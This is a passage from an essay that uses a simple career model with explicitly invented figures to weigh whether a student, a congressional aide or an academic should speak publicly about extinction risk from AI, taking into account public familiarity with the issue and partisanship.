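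### The career model with new numbers

The earlier model assumed a ten-year wait, with a 5% risk each year of being too late. In that model, speaking out cut the student's chance of getting an influential post from 10% to 6%, and staying silent was worth 2.4 times as much as speaking out.

If employers have now heard so much about AI risk that speaking out lowers her chance only to 9%, then silence is worth about 0.6, and she should speak.

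But familiarity can also make her statement less valuable. If hundreds of researchers, several company heads and a Nobel laureate are already saying that AI could kill everyone, her statement may be worth only 0.3, which again makes silence the better choice. A fall of this size is believable because, in the Harvard survey, people who had heard a great deal about the subject changed their estimates only about a quarter as much as people who had heard a little.

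Partisanship, by contrast, increases the penalty for speaking out. If employers hear her warning as an attack on the governing party, it might cut her chance of the post from 10% to 5%. Silence would then be worth about 3, more than in the original example. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Chance of the post if she speaks | Value of silence | Best choice if speaking is worth 1 | Best choice if speaking is worth 0.3 |
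|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (employers find her partisan) | 3.0 | stay quiet | stay quiet |
| 6% (the original example) | 2.4 | stay quiet | stay quiet |
| 9% (employers hardly mind) | 0.6 | speak | stay quiet |
| 10% (employers don't mind) | 0 | speak | speak |
| 11% (her writing impresses them) | −0.6 | speak | speak |

If familiarity halved both the penalty for speaking and the value of speaking, her decision would stay the same. In the third row of the table, the penalty has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level and the value, at worst, to just under a third, so silence is still worth about twice as much as speech. People who argue that researchers should speak up because everyone else now does are considering the lower penalty but overlooking that the value of speaking has also fallen.

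The researcher's best response may be to say something others aren't saying. A tenth open letter about extinction is probably worth less than 0.3. Explaining what a particular bill would do about a particular danger could be worth much more, especially to voters who already believe in the danger but don't rank it as urgent.

If the yearly risk of being too late is 20% instead of 5%, a loss of one percentage point makes silence worth only 0.1, and she should speak even if her statement is worth 0.3. Anyone who thinks companies and governments will make the decisive choices within a few years should use a yearly risk of around 20%. At that risk, even the partisan penalty makes silence worth only about 0.5, so she should still speak if her statement is worth 1.

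### An aide, an academic and a student

A congressional aide gains the least from speaking publicly. She already has a post, and if she hopes to move to a committee within a year, staying quiet makes more sense because the wait is short. But she can now speak more easily in private, because she no longer has to introduce extinction as her own strange idea. She can put Quinnipiac's poll in a memo, mention that company heads have said similar things, and ask what the member intends to do about it.

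Her party matters too. An aide to a Democrat who campaigned against the AI industry can easily raise the subject, though she may have trouble moving the conversation from data centres to loss of control. An aide to a Republican has to work around the president's remark about a hoax, but she can tell her boss that 44% of conservatives are worried about the end of humanity.

In the career model, an academic who doesn't want a government job loses nothing by speaking, so even a statement worth 0.3 is worth making. Her main risk is that colleagues will think less of her, and Field's survey suggests that fewer would than she might fear. Listeners also have less reason to suspect her motives than those of company heads. If she has tenure, she is especially well placed to speak. 80,000 Hours already hinted at this in 2023, when it said that a tenured researcher might have "a credible platform".

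The student has the hardest choice, because she doesn't know which of these people she will become. If she ends up in a laboratory, her silence will not have helped her. If she applies for a political appointment, somebody will read everything she ever posted, and by then either party might hold the White House. She can reduce that risk by leaving parties and politicians out of what she writes about AI, and she loses very little by doing so. She has less reason to leave out extinction, since a third of the country already rates the risk of it as high, and an employer will learn more about her from ten careful articles than from none.
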